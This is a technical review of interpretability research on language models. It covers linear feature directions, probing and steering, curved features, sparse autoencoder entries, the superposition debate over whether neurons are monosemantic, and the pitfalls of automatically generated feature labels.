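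The vector that reads a concept from a layer can differ from the vector that changes only that concept, even in two dimensions. Suppose the activation is (c + z, z), where c is the concept and z is an unrelated property. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) returns c exactly, but adding (1, −1) to the activation raises c by 2 and lowers z by 1. The vector that changes c alone is (1, 0), which is at 45 degrees to the probe's weight vector.

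A probe may also detect something that accompanies the concept. In Park and colleagues' example, if French texts are disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly detect gender. Williams and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, which philosophers have long studied in animals and people, of what makes a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. If the two always occur together in the data, a probe's accuracy can't show which one the representation stands for.

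*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies similar distinctions to refusal. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention that changing the layer changes refusals under the tested conditions. Neither supports the claim that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work on new attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

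Yao and colleagues find a further gap in the best-known work on refusal, which computed one vector and used it in two interventions. One added the vector to activations, and the other removed the part of each activation that lies along it. The vector's length affects only the addition. Both interventions worked, but they test different claims about what the vector is.

### Steering as evidence

Steering is the best evidence for directions, especially when the steering vector comes from different data than the test. Park and colleagues computed a vector for male versus female from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", used their inner product to convert it into a steering vector, and added it to LLaMA-2's final activation for the prompt "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and with the largest additions "king" dropped out of the top five. The balance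 between "king" and "King" stayed almost the same, so the vector had little effect on capitalisation.

The same kind of vector worked as a probe. One computed from French words and their Spanish translations separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender vector did not. Of the 27 concepts, only the relation between a thing and its part seemed to have no consistent direction. These results are hard to explain unless the model's final step represents many concepts as directions.

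Steering also works most easily at that final step. Adding a vector v there changes each token's logit by the inner product of v with the token's output vector. This change is the same in every context, so the experiment tests only whether it corresponds to the intended concept. When v is added in an earlier layer, later computation can alter its effect.

Steering also works in earlier layers. Strengthening the SAE entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the bridge. Lee and colleagues list similar results for sentiment, political leaning and sycophancy, and note that probing and steering tend to work best in middle layers. Park and colleagues' theory doesn't cover those layers, and Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem.

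### Curved and multi-dimensional features

Several features don't fit on a single line. Language models arrange calendar terms in circles and represent numbers in helices. One type of recurrent network encodes a token's position by distance from a centre, in layers like those of an onion. These cases contradict the strong hypothesis if "direction" means a single line. Circles are compatible with a looser version in which a feature may occupy a plane or a larger flat subspace, because two linear readouts can locate a point on a circle.

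In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for curved features in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as age, temperature or colour, and applied PCA to the activations from layer 19. The projected activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Smooth data tend to produce curves under PCA whatever the network does, so the team also moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another. The model's answers changed gradually too. The team admits that calling these shapes manifolds, the mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

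If a representation is curved, the point halfway between two values may not represent an intermediate value. Suppose hues lie on a circle. As in the Pizza algorithm, the midpoint of two neighbouring points is close to the circle, but the midpoint of two opposite points is the centre, which is equally far from every hue. Smooth changes in a model's answers along a straight line between neighbouring hues therefore don't show that the same will happen between distant ones.

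A sparse autoencoder can represent such a circle in more than one way. With four dictionary entries pointing to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, it can build a hue at 30 degrees from 0.87 of the first and 0.5 of the second. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because a small group of entries spans the whole shape. With twelve entries, it can give each hue its own entry, which they call tiling. Someone who inspects these twelve entries one at a time will see separate colour features and miss the circle they form.

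Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data that mixed a few known shapes at a time in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four entries at once. The shapes broke up across unrelated groups of entries when the SAEs could use fewer, and many redundant entries were active for each point when they could use more, which the team calls dilution. In the real language model, they found a mixture of capture and tiling that amounted to dilution. They suggest this could be one reason SAEs trained with different random seeds disagree, since many sets of entries can cover the same curve.

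It could also explain why steering with a single entry is often unreliable. On the circle of hues, an activation at 90 degrees has coordinates (0, 1). Adding 5 units of the entry at 0 degrees moves it to (5, 1), roughly the right direction but about five times as far from the centre as any hue the network normally computes. To move along the curve, the researcher would have to strengthen some entries while weakening others. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

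### One SAE entry, many effects

Even if an SAE entry always adds the same vector to a layer, its effect on the output may vary. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They studied three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 entries, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

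For each context in which an entry j is active, the method runs the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once with the entry and once without it. The difference between the two sets of logits is the effect of removing the entry:

Δ = logits without entry j − logits with entry j

Both runs use the reconstruction, so the SAE's errors don't count as part of the effect. The team collected up to 64 such vectors per entry and averaged the cosines between all pairs. A high average means removing the entry shifts the output in a similar direction each time. If the average was low, they checked for other patterns, such as two opposite directions, several distinct directions, or variation within a small subspace. These cosines compare changes in the logits, so they don't depend on the coordinates inside the model.

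The first group of entries came from a task about which country a city is in. The others came from four tasks, which were copying a word, matching words to labels, applying made-up rules and translating words. For these four, the team chose entries active in at least 90% of the examples.

| Entries | Enough data to analyse | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional structure |
|---|---|---|---|
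| City and country, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| City and country, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| City and country, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |
| Copying, matching, rules and translation, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 1% |

(The last row counts an entry once for each task in which it was selected.)

Among the 239 entries in the last row, 159 fitted none of the patterns and 74 had diffuse effects spread over many dimensions. But when the team removed nine of these entries together in the TopK SAE, accuracy on the matching task fell from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other entries with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

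Diffuse effects make sense for copying. If an entry helps the model repeat an earlier word, removing it should lower the logit of whichever word the model is copying, such as "apple" in one context and "car" in another. The effects were more structured for facts about countries, though usually along several directions. Removing an entry related to France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

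The results come from one layer of one fairly small model, and many entries had too few active contexts or no clear pattern. The measure also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so an entry could reliably lower the probability of "France" and still score as diffuse if it also shifted thousands of very unlikely tokens inconsistently. Those shifts would matter little to someone who only wants to control the answer.

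### Where "direction" remains a good approximation

Over short distances, a curve is almost straight. On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 along a tangent ends 0.005 away from the circle, while moving 1 ends 0.41 away. A single direction can therefore describe small changes to a curved feature well and large ones badly. This may be why a steering vector can work at moderate strength but produce nonsense at high strength.

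A small subspace describes a feature with many values, such as colour, better than a line does. As with a direction, researchers can read it with a few weighted sums and change it without affecting the dimensions outside it. Entries involved in copying need a different kind of description. Such an entry consistently raises the score of whichever word followed the current phrase last time, but no fixed direction in the output can express this, because the word changes with the text.

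## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that as directions, some must overlap, and activity along one will look like weak activity along others. This arrangement, called superposition, is the main reason researchers train sparse autoencoders instead of studying neurons directly. In late 2026, however, several of them argued that the neurons of large models contain little superposition.

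### Superposition and polysemanticity

A polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated kinds of input. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is a possible cause, but neurons can be polysemantic without it.

The features may not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but because the features are at right angles, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. With three features in two dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

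Distributed coding, which represents each item as a pattern across several neurons, can also look like superposition. Three neurons that encode whether an animal flies, swims or hunts at night have eight possible patterns. Someone who counts each pattern as a feature will find eight features in three dimensions, although the neurons represent only three properties.

Training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with the example of a network that has one on/off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network predicts that token perfectly and gives the other three tokens equal probability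 the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the network always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69.

### The toy model

To show that superposition can occur at all, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

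h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the output for one feature:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum covers all the other features and is called interference. It is zero if the directions are at right angles.

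When the features were nearly always active, the network represented the m most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest, much as PCA would. A version without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU and sparser features, the network represented more than m features. At first it put them in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions along one line. When one member of a pair is active, the other gets a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel.

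The change from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features also settled into a few regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i. The values clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions.

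### Five features in a plane

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Five vectors of length one point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The cosine between neighbours is 0.31, and the cosine between vectors two places apart is −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the five values before the ReLU are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

Without a ReLU, the squared errors would add up to 1.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the feature. The ReLU removes the two negative errors and leaves an error of 0.31 for each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 would remove these too, but it would also lower the correct value to 0.69. Lengthening the vectors can compensate for this. If |w|² is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the output is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

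The larger bias has a cost for weak signals. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 disappears. A milder bias therefore works better on average, as this comparison shows for inputs with exactly one active feature:

| Arrangement of five features in two dimensions | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Two at right angles, three ignored | 0.200 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one ignored | 0.067 |
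| Pentagon, no bias | 0.064 |
| Pentagon, bias −0.45, squared length 1.45 | 0.032 |
| Pentagon, bias −0.2, squared length 1.2 | 0.018 |

The pentagon fails badly for some pairs of features. If the first and third are both active at 1, their vectors add up to a shorter vector that points exactly along the second. The five outputs before the ReLU are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, so the strongest output belongs to the second feature, which is inactive. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. If each feature is active 5% of the time, as in one of Elhage and colleagues' pentagon experiments, only about 10% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. That share rises to 84% if each feature is active half the time.

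### What a plot of such a layer shows

If the five features are independent and equally frequent, each has the same variance s, and the covariance matrix of the layer is

C = s(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + w₅w₅ᵀ) = 2.5s × the identity matrix

The squared cosines of the five angles add up to 2.5, as do the squared sines, and the mixed terms cancel. The variance is therefore the same in every direction, and PCA finds no preferred axis. The same is true for three features in a triangle, two antipodal pairs at right angles, or a round cloud of noise, so we can't tell from the eigenvalues how many features there are.

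A scatter plot can still reveal them in this case because the plane is the whole layer, and sparse inputs would form five spokes. In wider layers, a plot no longer shows distinct spokes. If 400 features fill 30 dimensions evenly, any two perpendicular axes hold 2/30, or 6.7%, of the variance, and a plot keeps on average the same share of each feature's squared length. Hundreds of shortened spokes overlap, and inputs with several active features fill the gaps between them. With 4,096 dimensions, the share is 0.05%. So a shapeless blob on such a plot isn't evidence that the layer lacks structure. A researcher can make one feature visible by placing an axis along its direction, but only after finding that direction in some other way.

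### Related features can help each other

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes they found were "too elegant to be true" of real networks, and they expected superposition to generalise better than its geometry. The regular polygons depend on features being independent and equally common, but real features vary in frequency and often occur together.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so the features were known, but the correlations between them came from real text. The researchers found that interference can help the network.

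Suppose two words always appear together. The network can give both the same direction, each with a squared length of ½. The output for each word is then half its own signal plus half the other's, which adds up to the correct value, so one dimension can store both words. The outputs are wrong only if one word appears alone, in which case both are ½. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours this solution, because keeping n features at full length takes a total squared length of about n, while a projection onto m dimensions takes only m.

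In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and networks with 12 gave each feature its own direction. In a network that compressed the 10,000 words to 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle because each month helped the network reconstruct the seasonal words that appear with it, such as "Christmas" with "December". This agrees with Karkada and colleagues' explanation, which is based on word co-occurrence.

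Prieto and colleagues also report clusters of words with related meanings. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions, weaker with 800, and distinct again with 800 dimensions and weight decay. The evidence for the clusters is a set of UMAP plots, which can make weak clusters look strong. The changes in strength are therefore less certain than the month circle, which PCA also found in the word data itself.

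The toy polygons can therefore mislead readers into thinking that large models keep features as far apart as possible. Related features may be close together because they support each other. Even the toy model placed correlated features side by side when it lacked room to put them at right angles, and with less room still it merged them into their principal component.

A list of separate feature directions would omit the relationships between them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of five features, "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails", in three dimensions. If the first three form a triangle and the last two point in opposite directions at right angles to it, "rock" interferes with "paper" but not with "heads". Five separate labels would not show that the features belong to two games.

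### Evidence for superposition in large models

Part of the case for superposition is theoretical. High-dimensional spaces contain very many nearly perpendicular directions, and interference stays small if few features are active at once. If k features with random directions are fully active in d dimensions, the interference on another feature has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). For d = 4,096, that is 0.10 with 40 active features and 0.31 with 400. Language also has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people who probably appear less than once in a million tokens, including some of the researchers themselves.

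Mathematicians working on compressed sensing have shown that it is possible to recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero. But exact recovery is computationally hard in general. Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful recovery method might find features that the language model could not access. They chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it resembles an MLP layer and should have similar abilities.

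Their SAEs found many interpretable entries that matched no single neuron, and their largest dictionary had 256 times as many entries as the layer had neurons. This supports the superposition hypothesis, but the researchers chose the dictionary's size, so the number of entries isn't a count of the network's features. Larger dictionaries also split general entries into more specific ones, and several entries can cover a single curve. The argument also assumes that features are directions. Hewitt (2026) disputes this in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using a steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths.

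### The case against superposition in neurons

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is the most direct challenge to superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the original case for superposition and now argues that this case rested on misread examples.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in unused combinations of dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

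Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 seemed interpretable, and the layer seemed full of neurons that responded to unrelated mixtures of features. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in smaller versions, while different neurons responded to specific cars in larger ones. Based on the toy model, one would instead expect unrelated features to share neurons when a network has too few to represent each feature separately.

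Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows in small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

### What the 90% figure measures

Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, although many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and the audits could not yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

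The two figures measure different things. The 2023 project covered about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, and counted a neuron if a description by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variance in its activity. In the audits, the test was whether a pole had one main job. Counting poles also raises the newer figure, because a neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles even if the jobs are unrelated.

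Cammarata cautions that the share depends on the auditor's threshold for weak activity, the depth of the layer, and what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activity came from predicting that "boat" was the next word, which the team's tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. In closer studies of small samples, about 97% of the strong activity was not an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata calls the single score a rough indication and included it mainly because early readers wanted a number.

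The threshold also matters because a neuron in superposition can seem to respond to only one feature if we examine only its strongest activity. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for several secondary ones. Their strongest activity came almost entirely from the primary feature, while their weaker activity came from a mix of features.

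### What neurons do in the network

Later work looked at the effects of neurons as well as the text that activates them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which is evidence that weak activity matters little on average.

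They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could tell passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than telling those passages from closely related text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

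*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs but not from its output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John", because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John.

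Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a neuron that served two unrelated concepts with different outputs would add a mixture of both outputs whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts. In Part 2 of their study, steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but neurons were usually less accurate than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

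*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., ICML 2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that required the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons handled individual steps, and changing them altered the answer. These results remove one reason to prefer SAEs, but a neuron with a clear role in one task may have an unrelated role in another.

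### Replies to the neuron studies

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining a single prediction could therefore involve twenty times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest.

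The percentage of neurons kept also depends on which neurons are counted. For each token, Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or about 8%, and all the neurons in another expert that is always active. With that expert included, the share kept was about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough.

Routing may explain some of the cleanness. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed unusually selective on the tokens the router sent to their expert. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the effect therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

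*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widened as fewer experts processed each token. Elhage and colleagues had predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models because they can have more neurons for the same computation. But Cammarata found the two types of model roughly similar.

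Another reply concerns which text to test on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the purpose of interpretability is to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It proposes tests on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, attempts to bypass safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Friedman and colleagues' bracket experiments give this some support, because their simplified models matched the originals on familiar patterns but not on new ones.

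### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Even if every neuron in a model represented a single feature, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 altogether, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of these vectors can be at right angles to one another. If many more than 4,096 neurons represent distinct features, the residual stream contains superposition.

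Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. The work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Linsefors also cites a result from a method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components than neurons.

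SAEs trained on the residual stream could therefore still be useful even if Cammarata is right about neurons. But the dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed MLP neurons, where the two accounts conflict.

### Observations that would separate the views

Researchers could test whether superposition is common in neurons by training language models of different widths on the same text, as Cammarata did with image models. Narrower models should have more neurons that combine unrelated concepts if superposition is common, whereas their neurons should cover broader concepts if Cammarata is right. Language is a harder test of Cammarata's view than images, because the toy model produces superposition only when features are sparse, and text may contain many more rare features than labelled photographs.

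Comparing models trained from different random seeds could also help distinguish arbitrary packing from generalisation. Arbitrary packing should group different unrelated concepts in each run, while generalisation should link related concepts every time. The test is imperfect because correlations between features also influence which ones share a direction in the toy model.

A single well-tested circuit could be strong evidence for superposition if it stored a feature across neurons that mainly represent unrelated features, and later neurons recovered that feature from the combination. Researchers could check this by changing the combination while leaving the neurons' main signals intact. The car circuit appeared to store a feature this way, but on Cammarata's account, later neurons don't recover it.

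Researchers can also test the role of weak activity by removing it and comparing the model's knowledge of rare and common facts. Superposition should matter most for rare facts, and a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide much larger losses on them. If the model loses its knowledge of obscure people and places but keeps common knowledge, weak activity carries information that an audit of strong activity would miss. The case for superposition in neurons becomes much weaker if rare knowledge survives as well as common knowledge does.

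## Feature labels and what they leave out

The dispute over superposition in neurons depends partly on labels. In the audit of Qwen3-32B, a neuron could count as having one main job only if the auditor could describe that job. Labels are also the only practical way to search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which may have a million entries. Many labels describe their features well, but a phrase such as "references to coffee" can lead readers to conclusions that the label's author never tested.

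### How researchers make and score labels

Researchers run a large collection of text through the network and record where a neuron or SAE entry is active. A person or a language model then reads some of the active passages, often those with the strongest activity, and writes a short description. Researchers score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict activity on other passages.

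Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored feature labels with a test called detection. A judge model reads an SAE entry's label and 200 passages, half of which activate the entry, and decides which ones do. Guessing would score 0.5. For SAEs with about 32,000 entries, the average label scored 0.72, and only a quarter of labels scored above 0.8.

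They also showed the labelling model 40 examples from the whole range of activity, which avoided a common weakness of labels. A label based only on the strongest examples can miss what an entry responds to when it is less active. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script entry, for instance, responded mostly to other text when it was barely active.

### Four claims in one label

A reader can take a label to mean at least four things:

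| Claim | Meaning for an entry labelled "contracts" | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | When the entry is active, the text is about contracts | Read a sample of active passages |
| Match | The entry is active on all text about contracts and on nothing else | Also check passages about contracts where the entry might be inactive |
| Effect | Strengthening the entry makes the model write about contracts | Change the entry's activity and examine the output |
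| Concept | The network has a concept of contracts, and this entry carries it | Combine the tests above across many wordings and tasks, and look for the same unit with other methods |

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 passages are about contracts. The entry is active on 210 passages, and 200 of those are about contracts. Its precision is 200/210, or 95%, but its recall, the share of contract passages on which it is active, is 20%. Someone who reads only the active passages will find that nearly all of them are about contracts, but won't see the 800 contract passages on which the entry is inactive.

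The detection score won't reveal the contracts on which the feature is inactive either. A judge that recognises contracts perfectly and predicts activity whenever it sees one would be right about 95% of the active passages. It would also be right about 99% of a random sample of the 99,790 inactive passages, because only 800 of them are about contracts. The label would therefore score 97% on an equal mix of active and inactive passages, even though the feature misses four out of five contracts.

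Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address this by choosing inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. If half of the inactive passages in the example were about contracts, the score would fall to 73%, which would give a researcher reason to look for a narrower label, such as "contracts for house sales". Ma and colleagues found that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to leave out polysemanticity, so they also propose descriptions with separate components. An entry that responds to two unrelated things can then have both listed instead of one vague phrase.

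### One neuron, three meanings

A label may accurately describe what activates a feature in one dataset but not in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences from several datasets that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Each dataset suggested a clear but different label. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

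To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how it had chosen them. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, others contained the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, and 29 contained random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random-sentence sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

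The result for random directions is the most damaging, because a random direction should have no meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster and have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own part of the activation space, so the cluster furthest along a direction differs between datasets. A clear theme among the top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron detects that theme.

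Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this should happen in a single dataset for one in 60 pairs of neuron and word. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, while chance would produce fewer than one in ten million. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which would have exposed the problem with neuron 221.

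### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined labels in a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. One feature in layer 18 was labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which was mostly accurate. It was active on English words such as "coffee" and "espresso" and on coffee terms in German and Japanese, but not on some specialist terms, including "ristretto" and "crema". When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

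An entry in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", which also occurs in "coffin". The researchers suppressed the entry and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote about a coffin, while the modified one used words like "casket". Another entry, with a label about Morocco, responded to the letters "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

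An effect test with the wrong prompts could have seemed to confirm the mistaken label. Suppressing the token "coff" should make "coffee" less likely too, so a researcher who tried only prompts about drinks would probably have concluded that the entry represented the concept of coffee. The funeral prompt was informative because the two explanations predict different results for it.

Labels were also a poor guide to how entries differed. Five entries in layer 18 had labels related to coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how active all five entries were on each list. After rescaling, the entry with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. An entry labelled as about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on "cup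 of poison". Across the model's 32 layers, more than 150 labels mentioned coffee, and three of those entries had identical labels but behaved differently.

These are selected examples, and Ronge and colleagues don't estimate how many labels are wrong. They also found abstract labels that fit well, including one for regret, mourning and sadness. Some errors would be easy to catch automatically, such as a label about climate change on an entry that was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

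Labels such as "reasoning" could reflect a similar confusion between words and ideas. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse training can favour stable cues that accompany reasoning over the more varied activity of reasoning itself. An entry might then respond to words like "therefore" in any text. They test a label by inserting tokens associated with the entry into other text and by using a language model to look for counterexamples.

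### Measuring what a feature misses

The coffin is a false positive, which researchers can find by reading enough active passages. Missed cases are harder to find because they are among the passages that don't activate the entry. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for them by generating new text. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated an entry and asked it for ten similar ones. They define the entry's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that also activate it.

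They left labels out of the procedure so that a bad label could not cause a low result. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the entry, which the team attributes to labels that were too general or imprecise.

The main test used an SAE with about a million entries, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of the entries tested, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check the quality of the generated passages, the team asked annotators to compare them blind with the originals. The annotators rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate an entry as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

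About 6% of the entries that seemed easy to interpret missed at least half of the similar text. This low rate is fairly reassuring for common, simple features, but the test excluded most of the dictionary. An entry qualified only if it was active often enough and stayed active when the team shortened its examples, and 79% of the entries in SAEs of this size did not qualify. The interpretability scores also came from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found SAEBench's measures noisier than researchers had assumed.

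Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 entries and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid the known problems of large dictionaries.

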